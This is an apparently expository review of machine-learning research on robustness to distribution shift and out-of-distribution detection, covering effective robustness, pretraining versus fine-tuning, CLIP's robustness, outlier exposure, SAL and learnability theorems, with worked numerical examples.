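When researchers plot many models' accuracy on ordinary test data against their accuracy on a shifted version, the points often fall close to a straight line. This holds across different architectures, settings and training methods, as long as the models trained from scratch on the same kind of data. The fit is usually best after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.) If A is a model's ordinary accuracy and A′ its shifted accuracy, the line is:

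Φ⁻¹(A′) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(A) + b

Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is how far a model lies above this line:

ER = A′ − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(A) + b)

Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A model with 84% ordinary accuracy should get about 69% on the shifted data. If a pretrained model with the same ordinary accuracy gets 75%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points. A second pretrained model might get 93% on ordinary data and 84% on shifted data. This is almost exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is about zero, but most developers would still prefer it because it makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of data. Effective robustness is useful for testing whether pretraining helps specifically with the shift, but much less useful for choosing a model.

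In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) point out that training on a random part of the same dataset moves a model along the line but not off it. More data of the same kind therefore raises accuracy without adding effective robustness.

Recent work still finds this relation. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on shifts that get gradually stronger. Larger models lost less accuracy, but ordinary and shifted accuracy remained correlated. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) compares two losses for training MoCo v3, a self-supervised encoder. The encoder that was better on ordinary images did at least as well as the other on three shifted versions of ImageNet.

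### What the task data leave open

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, used effective robustness to find out which failures pretraining can prevent. They fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared it with the results of 55 pretrained models that other developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the 55 were far above the line on ImageNet Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photos collected much as the original was, the best of them had an effective robustness of only 1.80%. The largest model had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned images, so a lack of scale doesn't seem to explain the small gain on ImageNet-V2.

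Their explanation starts from a theorem about logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. Suppose the task data vary only in some directions of the input space, which together form a subspace W. If gradient descent starts from weights w₀ and runs until the loss reaches its minimum, the final weights are:

ŵ = w\* + proj(w₀)

Here w\* depends only on the task data and lies in W, and proj(w₀) is the part of the initial weights at right angles to W. Pretraining can affect the result only through proj(w₀).

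A two-dimensional example shows why. Let x₁ be 1 for the shape of a car and −1 for the shape of a truck, and let x₂ be 0 by day and 1 at night. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means "car". Every training photo was taken by day, and a quarter of the labels for each shape are wrong. Without some errors, the loss would have no minimum and the first weight would grow forever. With them, the best weight for x₁ is log 3, or about 1.10, which gives a car shape a 75% probability of being a car. Each term in a weight's gradient is multiplied by the matching input, and x₂ is 0 in every training photo, so training never changes the second weight.

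| Starting weights | Final weights | Car by day (1, 0) | Car at night (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random: (0.3, −2) | (1.10, −2) | 1.10, car | −0.90, truck |
| Pretrained: (0.3, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 1.10, car | 1.10, car |

Both models give the same answers by day, but only the pretrained one is right at night, because its initial weights already made its output independent of darkness. Bad pretraining could just as easily have given it a harmful second weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real case in which a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 became highly sensitive to tennis balls, an ImageNet class unrelated to CIFAR-10.

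The theorem also implies that pretraining can't remove some biases. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The data vary in both animal and setting, so they determine the weights for both, and the final model will rely partly on the setting whatever weights it started with. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift "in-support" if the new inputs could plausibly have come from the training data, as when more of the cats are outdoors. They call it "out-of-support" if some of the inputs could not, as with photos taken at night. As a rule of thumb, they propose that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to out-of-support inputs but can't correct biases in the task data.

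### Tints, flips and sketches

A deep network has many layers, and fine-tuning changes all of them, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore built four shifts by altering ImageNet. Two were in-support:

- Half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and half had a random tint, while every test image had a random one.
- Half of the classes made up 20% of the training images and 80% of the test images.

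The other two shifts were out-of-support. In one, only the test images were tinted, and in the other, only the test images were upside down. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained transformers in several ways and compared them with one trained from scratch. Effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts.

The boundary between the two kinds isn't sharp. When 90% of the training images had their class's tint, pretraining helped somewhat, perhaps because random tints were so rare that handling them was almost extrapolation. Very gentle fine-tuning also preserved some robustness to the misleading tints, since it left the model close to a pretrained classifier that had never learned them. But such fine-tuning generally lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images.

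The researchers tested the rule on natural shifts by training a classifier to tell ImageNet photos from shifted images. They used it to pick out the shifted images that could have come from ImageNet, which count as "in-support". On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the remaining images than on the in-support ones. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The evidence from sketches is fairly limited, though, because only 162 of nearly 51,000 were in-support.

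ImageNet-V2 is a partial exception. The classifier marked 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images as out-of-support, but pretraining barely helped on those either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these photos look much like ImageNet's and are simply harder. If so, we can still use the rule to identify failures that pretraining won't fix, but it doesn't guarantee that pretraining will help on data marked as out-of-support.

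It is less clear how far these results apply to self-supervised learning. The controlled experiments used two models, CLIP, which learned from captions, and AugReg, which learned from labels. For the 55 models, the paper gives supervised learning and CLIP as examples of the pretraining methods and doesn't single out any model trained on images alone. The theorem holds for any initial weights, so the limit on correcting biases should also apply to self-supervised models, but the size of the benefit under extrapolation could be quite different.

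### Sixty-four de-biased examples

If pretraining handles extrapolation, a small task dataset may be enough, as long as it is free of misleading patterns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise blond hair in photos from the CelebA dataset. There, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and fail on blond men. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair colour it classified least accurately.

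A CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on only 64 images of women. Half were original photos, and half were copies edited to change the hair from blond to dark or the reverse. This model had both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on this kind of data also became more robust, but needed far more examples to reach similar accuracy. The pretrained model also generalised better from women to men.

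The figure of 64 slightly understates the work involved, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such sets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer with a good pretrained model may gain more from cleaning a few labelled examples than from collecting many biased ones.

The two remedies also work together. In one test, models identified land use in satellite images from later years than their training data, and were scored on the region where they were least accurate. Pretraining helped, and so did retraining the final layer with equal weight on each region. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and combining them made the models most robust.

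### Which unlabelled data help?

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) tested an encoder trained by contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 with corrupted images. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as corruption moved each class's average features further from their original position. The same relation appeared when the researchers estimated the original averages by clustering, without labels. Including unlabelled corrupted images in pretraining might limit this movement.

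*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the source of the unlabelled data matters. Its main example is classifying land cover, such as grassland, from a series of satellite measurements. The labelled data came from outside Africa and the out-of-distribution data from Africa. The model first learned to predict the local climate from the satellite measurements, then trained on the land-cover labels. The first step needs no land-cover labels, but it isn't strictly self-supervised because the climate records come from a separate source.

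This pretraining raised accuracy in Africa from 58.3% to 61.0% but lowered accuracy outside Africa from 75.9% to 72.5%. Giving the model the climate data as an extra input slightly raised accuracy outside Africa but lowered accuracy in Africa to 54.8%, probably because climate relates to land cover differently there. The full In-N-Out method uses the model with climate inputs to label more data from outside Africa, then trains the pretrained model on those labels. It reached 77.4% outside Africa and 61.5% in Africa.

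Xie and colleagues then repeated the pretraining with equal, smaller amounts of unlabelled data from different places.

| Unlabelled data used in pretraining | Accuracy outside Africa | Accuracy in Africa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside Africa only | 69.7% | 57.7% ± 1.6 |
| Africa only | 69.9% | 59.3% ± 1.0 |
| Both | 70.1% | 59.8% ± 1.0 |

They conclude that OOD unlabelled data are crucial. This result makes sense and fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule, since the model can learn about directions missing from the labelled set only from the African data. But the evidence is weak, because the differences are only about two points and the 90% intervals overlap. They found no significant difference in a second task, recognising cropland in nearby American states, and attribute this to the smaller shift.

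They also prove that, in a linear model, pretraining of this kind never raises the expected error under any covariate shift. The proof assumes that unlabelled data from both sources is unlimited and that the climate and the land cover depend on the same small set of features. The guarantee does not cover pretraining tasks that depend on other features.

### Uneven gains on real shifts

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test of unlabelled data in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets with realistic shifts, such as new hospitals or countries. For six of these, they pretrained a model on the unlabelled data by self-supervision, using SwAV for images and masked-word prediction for text, and then fine-tuned it on the labelled data. The table shows results on the shifted test data. F1 is a score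 out of 100 that penalises both missed animals and false identifications, averaged here over species.

| Task and measure | Source of the unlabelled data | Labels only | With self-supervised pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumours in tissue slides, accuracy | The test hospital | 82.0% | 91.4% |
| Land use from satellite, accuracy in the worst region | The test years | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| Animals in camera-trap photos, F1 | Other cameras | 32.2 | 29.0 |
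| Wealth from satellite, correlation | The test countries | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group | Other comments | 66.6% | 65.7% |
| Star ratings of reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | The test reviewers | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Only the tumour task shows a large gain. Its results also varied the most between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the model trained on labels alone. Pretraining reduced this to 2.0, which may matter as much to a hospital as the higher average. Changing the image colours during training probably helped, because hospitals stain their slides differently. But the labels-only model also trained with colour changes, so they can't explain the whole gain.

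Unlabelled data from the test setting evidently did not guarantee a gain. The wealth task also had them, but its score fell slightly, though by no more than the variation between runs. The camera-trap task had only images from other cameras, which may be one reason pretraining failed there. Labelling the "unlabelled" images would have helped far more in the land-use and camera-trap tasks, raising their scores to 58.7% and 44.0 respectively.

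Many of these models were already pretrained on ImageNet or, for text, on BERT's large training corpus, so the table mostly measures what further pretraining on task-specific data adds. Sagawa and colleagues note that the earlier, broad pretraining had not been enough for the models to generalise well either. They suggest combining broad and task-specific data more carefully, and point out that image changes such as cropping, on which SwAV depends, have no good equivalent for text or molecules.

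### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

All the pretrained models in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison had been fine-tuned. Fang and colleagues report that without fine-tuning, CLIP loses only about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. They cite Andreassen and colleagues, who found that effective robustness falls almost continuously during fine-tuning.

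Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, and a model predicts:

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ belong to the pretrained encoder and v is the new final layer. Pretraining set both b₁ and b₂ to 3, which is the right pattern but the wrong scale. The final layer starts at v = 0, and x₂ is 0 throughout the task data.

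Linear probing changes only v. It ends with v = 20/3, so the model outputs 20x₁ + 20x₂, which is also correct on inputs where x₂ isn't 0.

Fine-tuning changes b₁ as well. With very small steps, v changes in proportion to b₁, and b₁ changes in proportion to v, which keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −9. Training stops when v · b₁ = 20, so v = 4 and b₁ = 5. But b₂ is still 3, because no training example involved x₂. The model now predicts 20x₁ + 12x₂, which is correct on the task data but wrong on inputs that involve x₂. Fine-tuning increased only the encoder's weight on x₁, and the final layer adjusted to that larger weight. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

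They propose linear probing first, then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, probing has already reduced the error to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, fine-tuning can still improve the encoder, but it is less likely to change it drastically because it starts with a reasonably good final layer.

They compared the three methods on ten shifts, using encoders pretrained with CLIP or versions of MoCo. The table gives the averages and the accuracy on shifted data for three of the ten. In the animal test, for example, the models trained on black bears and had to recognise polar bears as bears. CIFAR-10.1 is a close copy of CIFAR-10.

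| Method | Ordinary data, average | Shifted data, average | New kinds of known animals | From sketches to photos, clip art and paintings | CIFAR-10.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 77.8% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 82.6% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, where the shifted images closely resemble the ordinary ones. Stopping fine-tuning early didn't remove the problem. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. These results also show that the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy doesn't always hold, since fine-tuning improved accuracy on ordinary images but reduced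 it on shifted ones.

The measured changes in features only partly support the theory. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary inputs by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted inputs by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of ordinary inputs will move more, but in the simple example, the features of inputs outside the task data don't move at all. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both movements to about 0.001, which fits the explanation better.

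The advice also depends on good features. Fine-tuning an older version of MoCo did better than linear probing, even on shifted data. Probing first also does not help with biases in the labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it on their in-support shifts and saw no benefit.

Even a stronger encoder needs careful fine-tuning. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024) found that models pretrained on large datasets are not always more robust after fine-tuning, so developers who compare encoders before fine-tuning may choose one that is less robust afterwards.

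### Where does CLIP's robustness come from?

CLIP was the first well-known model with large effective robustness on many natural shifts, and researchers have disagreed about the reason. Pretraining on unlabelled images alone might reproduce this robustness if it comes from the variety of CLIP's training images, but not if it comes from their captions.

Fang and colleagues first tested whether training on captions explained CLIP's robustness. They found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained one model to match these photos with their text and another to classify them by label. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, both models had roughly the same accuracy on the shifted test sets, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP. Changing the wording of the class names at test time didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Some wordings increased effective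 robustness, but only by reducing accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect.

The experiment most relevant to unlabelled data used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photos on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. The researchers took a SimCLR encoder trained on the photos alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photos whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same photos with all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

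By contrast, models trained with SimCLR and related methods on ImageNet's images alone had little or no effective robustness. So the self-supervised task contributed little on its own, and the broader set of images mattered much more. This is encouraging for Dietterich's proposal to train on all available data. But the labelled photos in the YFCC experiment also came from YFCC, so some of the robustness may have come from a more varied labelled set. A model trained on those labelled photos alone was too inaccurate for a useful comparison.

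The finding about ImageNet-only training may not hold for every network. Singh (2023) reports in *Benchmarking Low Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that earlier work suggests that, among models pretrained on ImageNet, self-supervised transformers are more robust than supervised transformers and convolutional networks. Fang and colleagues tested older methods, which developers mostly used with convolutional networks.

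CLIP's robustness does not come mainly from training on images that closely match the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy.

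Their next paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), cut the training data more drastically, to about 57 million natural photos with no drawings, paintings or other renditions. CLIP models trained on these photos did much worse on renditions than models trained on equally large samples of ordinary web data, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were renditions. Replacing some of the photos with renditions greatly improved the results.

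The two findings are compatible. Removing the closest matches to a test set of sketches probably leaves many other drawings in the training data, which may be enough for CLIP to learn how drawings relate to photos. Removing the whole style prevents this. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to extrapolate to drawings therefore comes from training on drawings. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) similarly questions whether current tests are hard enough to show that CLIP is robust to styles it never saw in training.

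Varied training data can still help with a style missing from it. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on different mixtures of styles and found that more variety improved accuracy on a style left out of training. How much it helped depended heavily on the style. Models trained without sketches named 30.1% of them correctly, while models trained without quick line drawings named only 4.8% of those correctly. Even the most varied mixtures did not match the accuracy gained from training on similar examples.

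In the same experiments, when the training data included a style for only some classes, the models did worse on the other classes in that style than if they had never trained on the style at all. The models had probably learned to use the style as a clue to the classes that appeared in it. That would be the kind of bias Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe, but in the pretraining data. A large web collection could easily contain such gaps, for example if it had many cartoons of cats and almost none of tuk-tuks.

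## Can unlabelled data collected in use show where the labelled set ends?

A system in use also collects unlabelled data. These data contain the novel inputs that the system meets, unlike a web-scale pretraining set. For example, a camera on an Indian road records mostly cars, trucks and motorcycles, but also some tuk-tuks. Although nobody has marked which images are novel, a developer can use the mix to estimate how many novel inputs a detector misses and to train a better detector.

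### Estimating the share of missed inputs

Liu and colleagues, who include Dietterich, use such a mix to set the threshold on a novelty score. They need a clean set that contains only known classes, and an unlabelled mix in which a share α is novel. Let F_known(x), F_novel(x) and F_mix(x) be the shares of known inputs, novel inputs and the mix that score at or below a threshold x. The mix contains only known and novel inputs, so:

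F_mix(x) = (1 − α) F_known(x) + α F_novel(x)

The developer can measure F_mix and F_known. If α is also known, the share of novel inputs that the detector misses follows:

F_novel(x) = [F_mix(x) − (1 − α) F_known(x)] / α

Suppose the mix holds 10,000 inputs and α is 0.1, so 1,000 of them are novel. Suppose also that 80% of known inputs and 73% of the mix fall below some threshold. Then 7,300 inputs from the mix fall below it, and 7,200 of those are known (80% of 9,000). The other 100 must be novel, so the developer can work out, without identifying any novel inputs, that the detector misses 10% of them.

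The method repeats this calculation for every possible threshold. It then chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most a target q, such as 5%, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

Dividing by α magnifies small errors. If 74% of the mix had fallen below the threshold instead of 73%, the estimated miss rate would have been 20%. Even with 10,000 inputs in each set, this estimate has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points from chance alone.

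Liu and colleagues prove that the detector will miss at most a share q + ε of novel inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each set contains n inputs and:

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

With α at 0.1 and both ε and δ at 0.05, this requires about 315,000 inputs in each set, or about 35 million if only 1% of the mix is novel. The bound is loose, though. In a simulation with α at 0.1, 10,000 inputs gave a detection rate that the theorem guarantees only with about 860,000. Small samples do fail in practice. With 100 inputs in each set and 1% of the mix novel, which is only about one novel input, the method caught 71% of novel inputs on average, against a target of 98%.

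The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the novelty score. If the score were random, the method would still catch 95% of novel inputs, but only by flagging 95% of all inputs. A better encoder therefore reduces false alarms. On six standard benchmarks, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and it was higher on images.

### When α is wrong

Developers rarely know α exactly. An overestimate preserves the guarantee, as long as novel inputs tend to score higher than known ones. But using 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the example raises the estimated miss rate from 10% to 45%, so the developer would choose a much lower threshold than necessary, which can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated α by at most 0.01, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

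An underestimate is more dangerous. With an estimate of 0.08, the formula gives a miss rate of −7.5%. This would count as meeting the target, so the method might raise the threshold further, even though the detector already misses 10% of the novel inputs.

A developer can estimate α, the share of novel inputs in the mix, by having a person check a random sample. If 50 of 500 inputs are novel, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%, and the developer can use the upper figure. The researchers had not found a way to compute a guaranteed upper bound automatically.

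The guarantee also assumes that future novel inputs come from the same source as those in the mix, although their share may change. This assumption is reasonable for a survey of stream insects, where the same unlisted species keep turning up. It is less reliable for driving, where a new kind of vehicle may appear at any time, and it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker designs to evade the detector.

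### Training on outliers

The threshold method leaves the novelty score as it is. Outlier exposure uses extra data to improve the score itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be accurate on labelled inputs and unsure about a large collection of unrelated ones. For a labelled input x with label y, and an outlier x′, the loss is:

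L = −log p_y(x) − (λ/k) Σ_c log p_c(x′)

Here k is the number of classes, p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. With two classes, "car" and "truck", an outlier that the model calls a car with 99% probability adds 2.31λ to the loss. If the model splits its probability evenly, the outlier adds 0.69λ, the lowest possible amount.

The researchers tested the classifiers on kinds of novel input not used in training. The table shows the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability.

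| Known data | Outliers used in training | Without exposure | With exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Small web images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small web images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet classes | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

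Exposure also reduced the problem of generative models scoring house numbers as more familiar than their training images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 on house numbers, but only from 0.524 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using 50,000 web images worked almost as well as using many more, while a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers hardly improved. Images made by adding noise to the known ones didn't help, because the network memorised the noise pattern. But the outliers didn't have to resemble the novel inputs. Training a house-number classifier with natural scenes as outliers made it better at detecting emojis.

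Li and colleagues' finding that outlier exposure can reduce accuracy under covariate shift still applies. A more practical obstacle is that the method needs outliers that contain no known classes. If a developer used road images in which 90% of the objects belonged to known classes, most of the extra training would teach the model to be unsure about familiar objects such as cars.

### Filtering the mix with SAL

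SAL (Separate And Learn) first picks out inputs that are probably novel, and then trains a detector on them. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled set.
2. For each unlabelled input, treat the classifier's own prediction as the correct label and compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which training on that input would change the weights.
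3. Subtract the average gradient of the labelled set, and find the single direction v along which the remaining gradients are largest overall.
4. Score each unlabelled input by its squared gradient along v, and keep those that score above a threshold T as candidate outliers. T can be the level that 95% of labelled inputs fall below.
5. Train a detector to separate the labelled inputs from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier.

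The score in step 4 is:

τ = ⟨∇ℓ(x, ŷ) − ∇̄, v⟩²

Here ŷ is the predicted label, ∇ℓ(x, ŷ) is the gradient for input x, and ∇̄ is the average gradient on the labelled set. Suppose that, after subtracting ∇̄, nine familiar inputs have gradients of length 0.1 in various directions and one novel input has a gradient of length 3. The nine squared lengths add up to 0.09, while the novel input's squared length is 9. The direction v therefore points almost exactly along the novel input's gradient, even though only one input in ten is novel.

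SAL's filter works only if novel inputs produce large gradients. When a classifier gives its predicted label a probability close to 1, the loss on that label is nearly zero and so is the gradient. The filter will therefore tend to miss a tuk-tuk that the classifier confidently labels as a car, and confident errors like this are especially dangerous.

The filter makes many mistakes even on easy data. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and a mix containing 10% textures, it missed 30% of the textures and wrongly kept 3.7% of the familiar images. Out of 1,000 images, it would keep 70 textures and about 33 familiar images, so about a third of the candidates would be familiar. The detector trained on such candidates still accepted only 5.7% of new texture images as familiar (FPR@95). The errors probably do little harm because the labelled set contains many similar images marked as familiar.

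### What SAL's error bounds assume

Du and colleagues bound both of the filter's error rates. Leaving out constants, the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly keeps is at most about:

R\*/T + (1/T)√(d/n) + (1/T)√(d/((1 − π)m))

R\* is the lowest loss that any classifier of this type could reach on the known data. The number of weights is d, the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs are n and m, and π is the novel share of the mix (α in the threshold method). The bound on missed novel inputs has similar terms, plus one that disappears if the mix differs enough from the known data. ζ measures this difference by comparing average gradients. When R\* is close to zero, ζ must be at least 1.011√π, or about 0.32 for a mix that is 10% novel.

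A further theorem bounds the final detector's error relative to that of the best detector of the same type. The two errors will be close if there is enough data, R\* is small and ζ is large enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee a low error if every detector of that type performs badly.

The proofs also assume that the loss is smooth and the weights are bounded, which is reasonable. The required sample sizes are harder to meet. Modern networks usually have far more weights than labelled images, so √(d/n) alone can exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. The requirement on ζ must also hold for every sufficiently accurate classifier, which in effect assumes that the novel inputs are noticeable. The researchers checked this requirement with textures, where ζ was 2.49 against a required 0.71 for a mix that was half novel, but textures look very different from CIFAR-100's objects.

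I would therefore use the theorems to understand when SAL should work, and the experiments to judge how well it does.

### How much depends on meeting the same novelty twice

In the main experiments, the novel images in the mix and the test came from the same dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, SAL accepted 1.9% of novel images on average. Outlier exposure, trained on the same unfiltered mix, accepted 18.9%, and an ordinary classifier scored by maximum softmax probability accepted 79.9%.

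Du and colleagues also ran a harder test in which the novel part of the mix was random images from elsewhere. The table compares both versions with KNN+, which applies nearest-neighbour distance to features from contrastive training and was the best method on average among those that used no unlabelled data. The known data are CIFAR-10, and the figures are FPR@95.

| Novel images | KNN+, no unlabelled data | SAL, same kind in the mix | SAL, other images in the mix |
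| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.0% | 0.02% | 4.9% |
| Places | 24.7% | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Textures | 9.7% | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 3.0% | 0.07% | 2.7% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 11.2% | 0.01% | 3.5% |
| Average | 10.3% | 0.7% | 7.5% |

Most of SAL's advantage disappeared when the test images were of a kind missing from the unlabelled mix, and KNN+ did better on two of the five sets. The comparison isn't exact, because SAL had half as many labelled images and trained for fewer steps in the harder test. But it suggests that unlabelled data from deployment help mainly by supplying examples of the novel inputs the detector will face.

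Near-OOD inputs remained difficult even when the mix contained them. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 in the mix, SAL accepted 24.5% of novel images as known. When the researchers split CIFAR-100 into 50 known and 50 novel classes, it accepted 29.7%. WOODS, the closest earlier method, accepted 38.9% and 41.3% in the same two tests.

None of these tests used a large pretrained encoder, but both methods should combine well with one. The threshold method works with any score, and SAL's filter should find more novel inputs if the encoder gives them distinctive features.

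### Why no detector works against every novelty

Learning theory explains why a detector trained only on known inputs needs help of some kind. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a single method could succeed whatever the known and novel sources were. (This is a different Fang from the one who studied CLIP.) They call detection learnable if the method's expected error approaches the best that its type of detector can achieve as the labelled set grows:

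E[R(A(S))] − min_h R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

A(S) is the detector that method A produces from the labelled set S, R is a detector's error on a mix of known and novel inputs, and h ranges over the detectors A could have produced. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair of sources under consideration.

Learning to flag novel inputs from a labelled set of known classes alone has been proved impossible if the known and novel inputs can come from any pair of sources. One reason is that both sources can produce the same input. If cars are a known class and tuk-tuks are not, a close-up of a windscreen could show either, and whether to flag it depends on how common tuk-tuks are. The labelled set doesn't show how common they are, because it contains only known classes.

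Even when known and novel inputs don't overlap, a learner may be unable to tell them apart. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a simple example in which every input is a number between 0 and 1 and only one number is novel. The known inputs come from a very long list that doesn't include it. A detector that rejected only that number would be perfect, but after 1,000 training examples the learner still can't tell which of the remaining numbers is novel. If it accepts numbers it hasn't seen, it will probably accept the novel one, and if it rejects them, it will reject nearly all future known inputs.

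This disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper that restricting the learner to a simple family of detectors would be enough if the family contained a perfect one. More generally, Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of sources that don't overlap. When α is 0.1, that limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from accepting everything.

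### Assumptions that make detection possible

The detector can succeed if the developer can rule out some kinds of novelty. The simplest assumption is that every novel input lies more than some distance τ from every possible known input. The detector can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the balls cover more of the known region.

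Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. In one, the method is certain to succeed eventually, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown source. In the other, the developer can calculate a sufficient number in advance.

| Assumption | Succeeds eventually? | Sufficient number known in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No overlap | Not always | Not always |
| A gap of at least τ | Yes | If the known region has a limited size |
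| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | Yes | If the known region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | Not always | Not always |
| No overlap, and the known inputs have a density on a convex region | Yes | Not always |

If the region of known inputs is convex, the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a detector can safely accept everything between its training examples. This method still fails if nearly all the known inputs lie on the edge of a disc, because the polygon that joins the training examples leaves out almost all of the edge. Requiring the known inputs to have a probability density rules this case out.

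"Smooth" here means that the density can't change abruptly. The researchers suggest that real data may often satisfy conditions like these, which would explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice despite the earlier results.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the original results from error rates to AUROC and reach similar conclusions. They show that nearest-neighbour distance works for far-OOD inputs when there is a gap and the space is bounded. They call the theory of near-OOD detection an open question, and conclude that different situations need different detectors.

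These theorems take the space of inputs as given, but an encoder changes that space. A better encoder can create a gap between two kinds of object whose features would be nearly the same under a weaker one. It can also reduce the data required by making the features vary in fewer directions, because filling a region with balls takes far more examples when there are many directions. Dividing a line of length 1 into steps of 0.1 gives ten cells, while dividing a 20-dimensional cube in the same way gives 10²⁰. The impossibility results still apply after pretraining, but pretraining can make the assumptions behind the positive results more realistic.

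Unlabelled data help in a different way, by showing which of the possible novelties is present. In the example with a single novel number, a mix of 10,000 inputs with α = 0.1 would contain that number about 1,000 times. The labelled set would never contain it, so the developer could identify it immediately.

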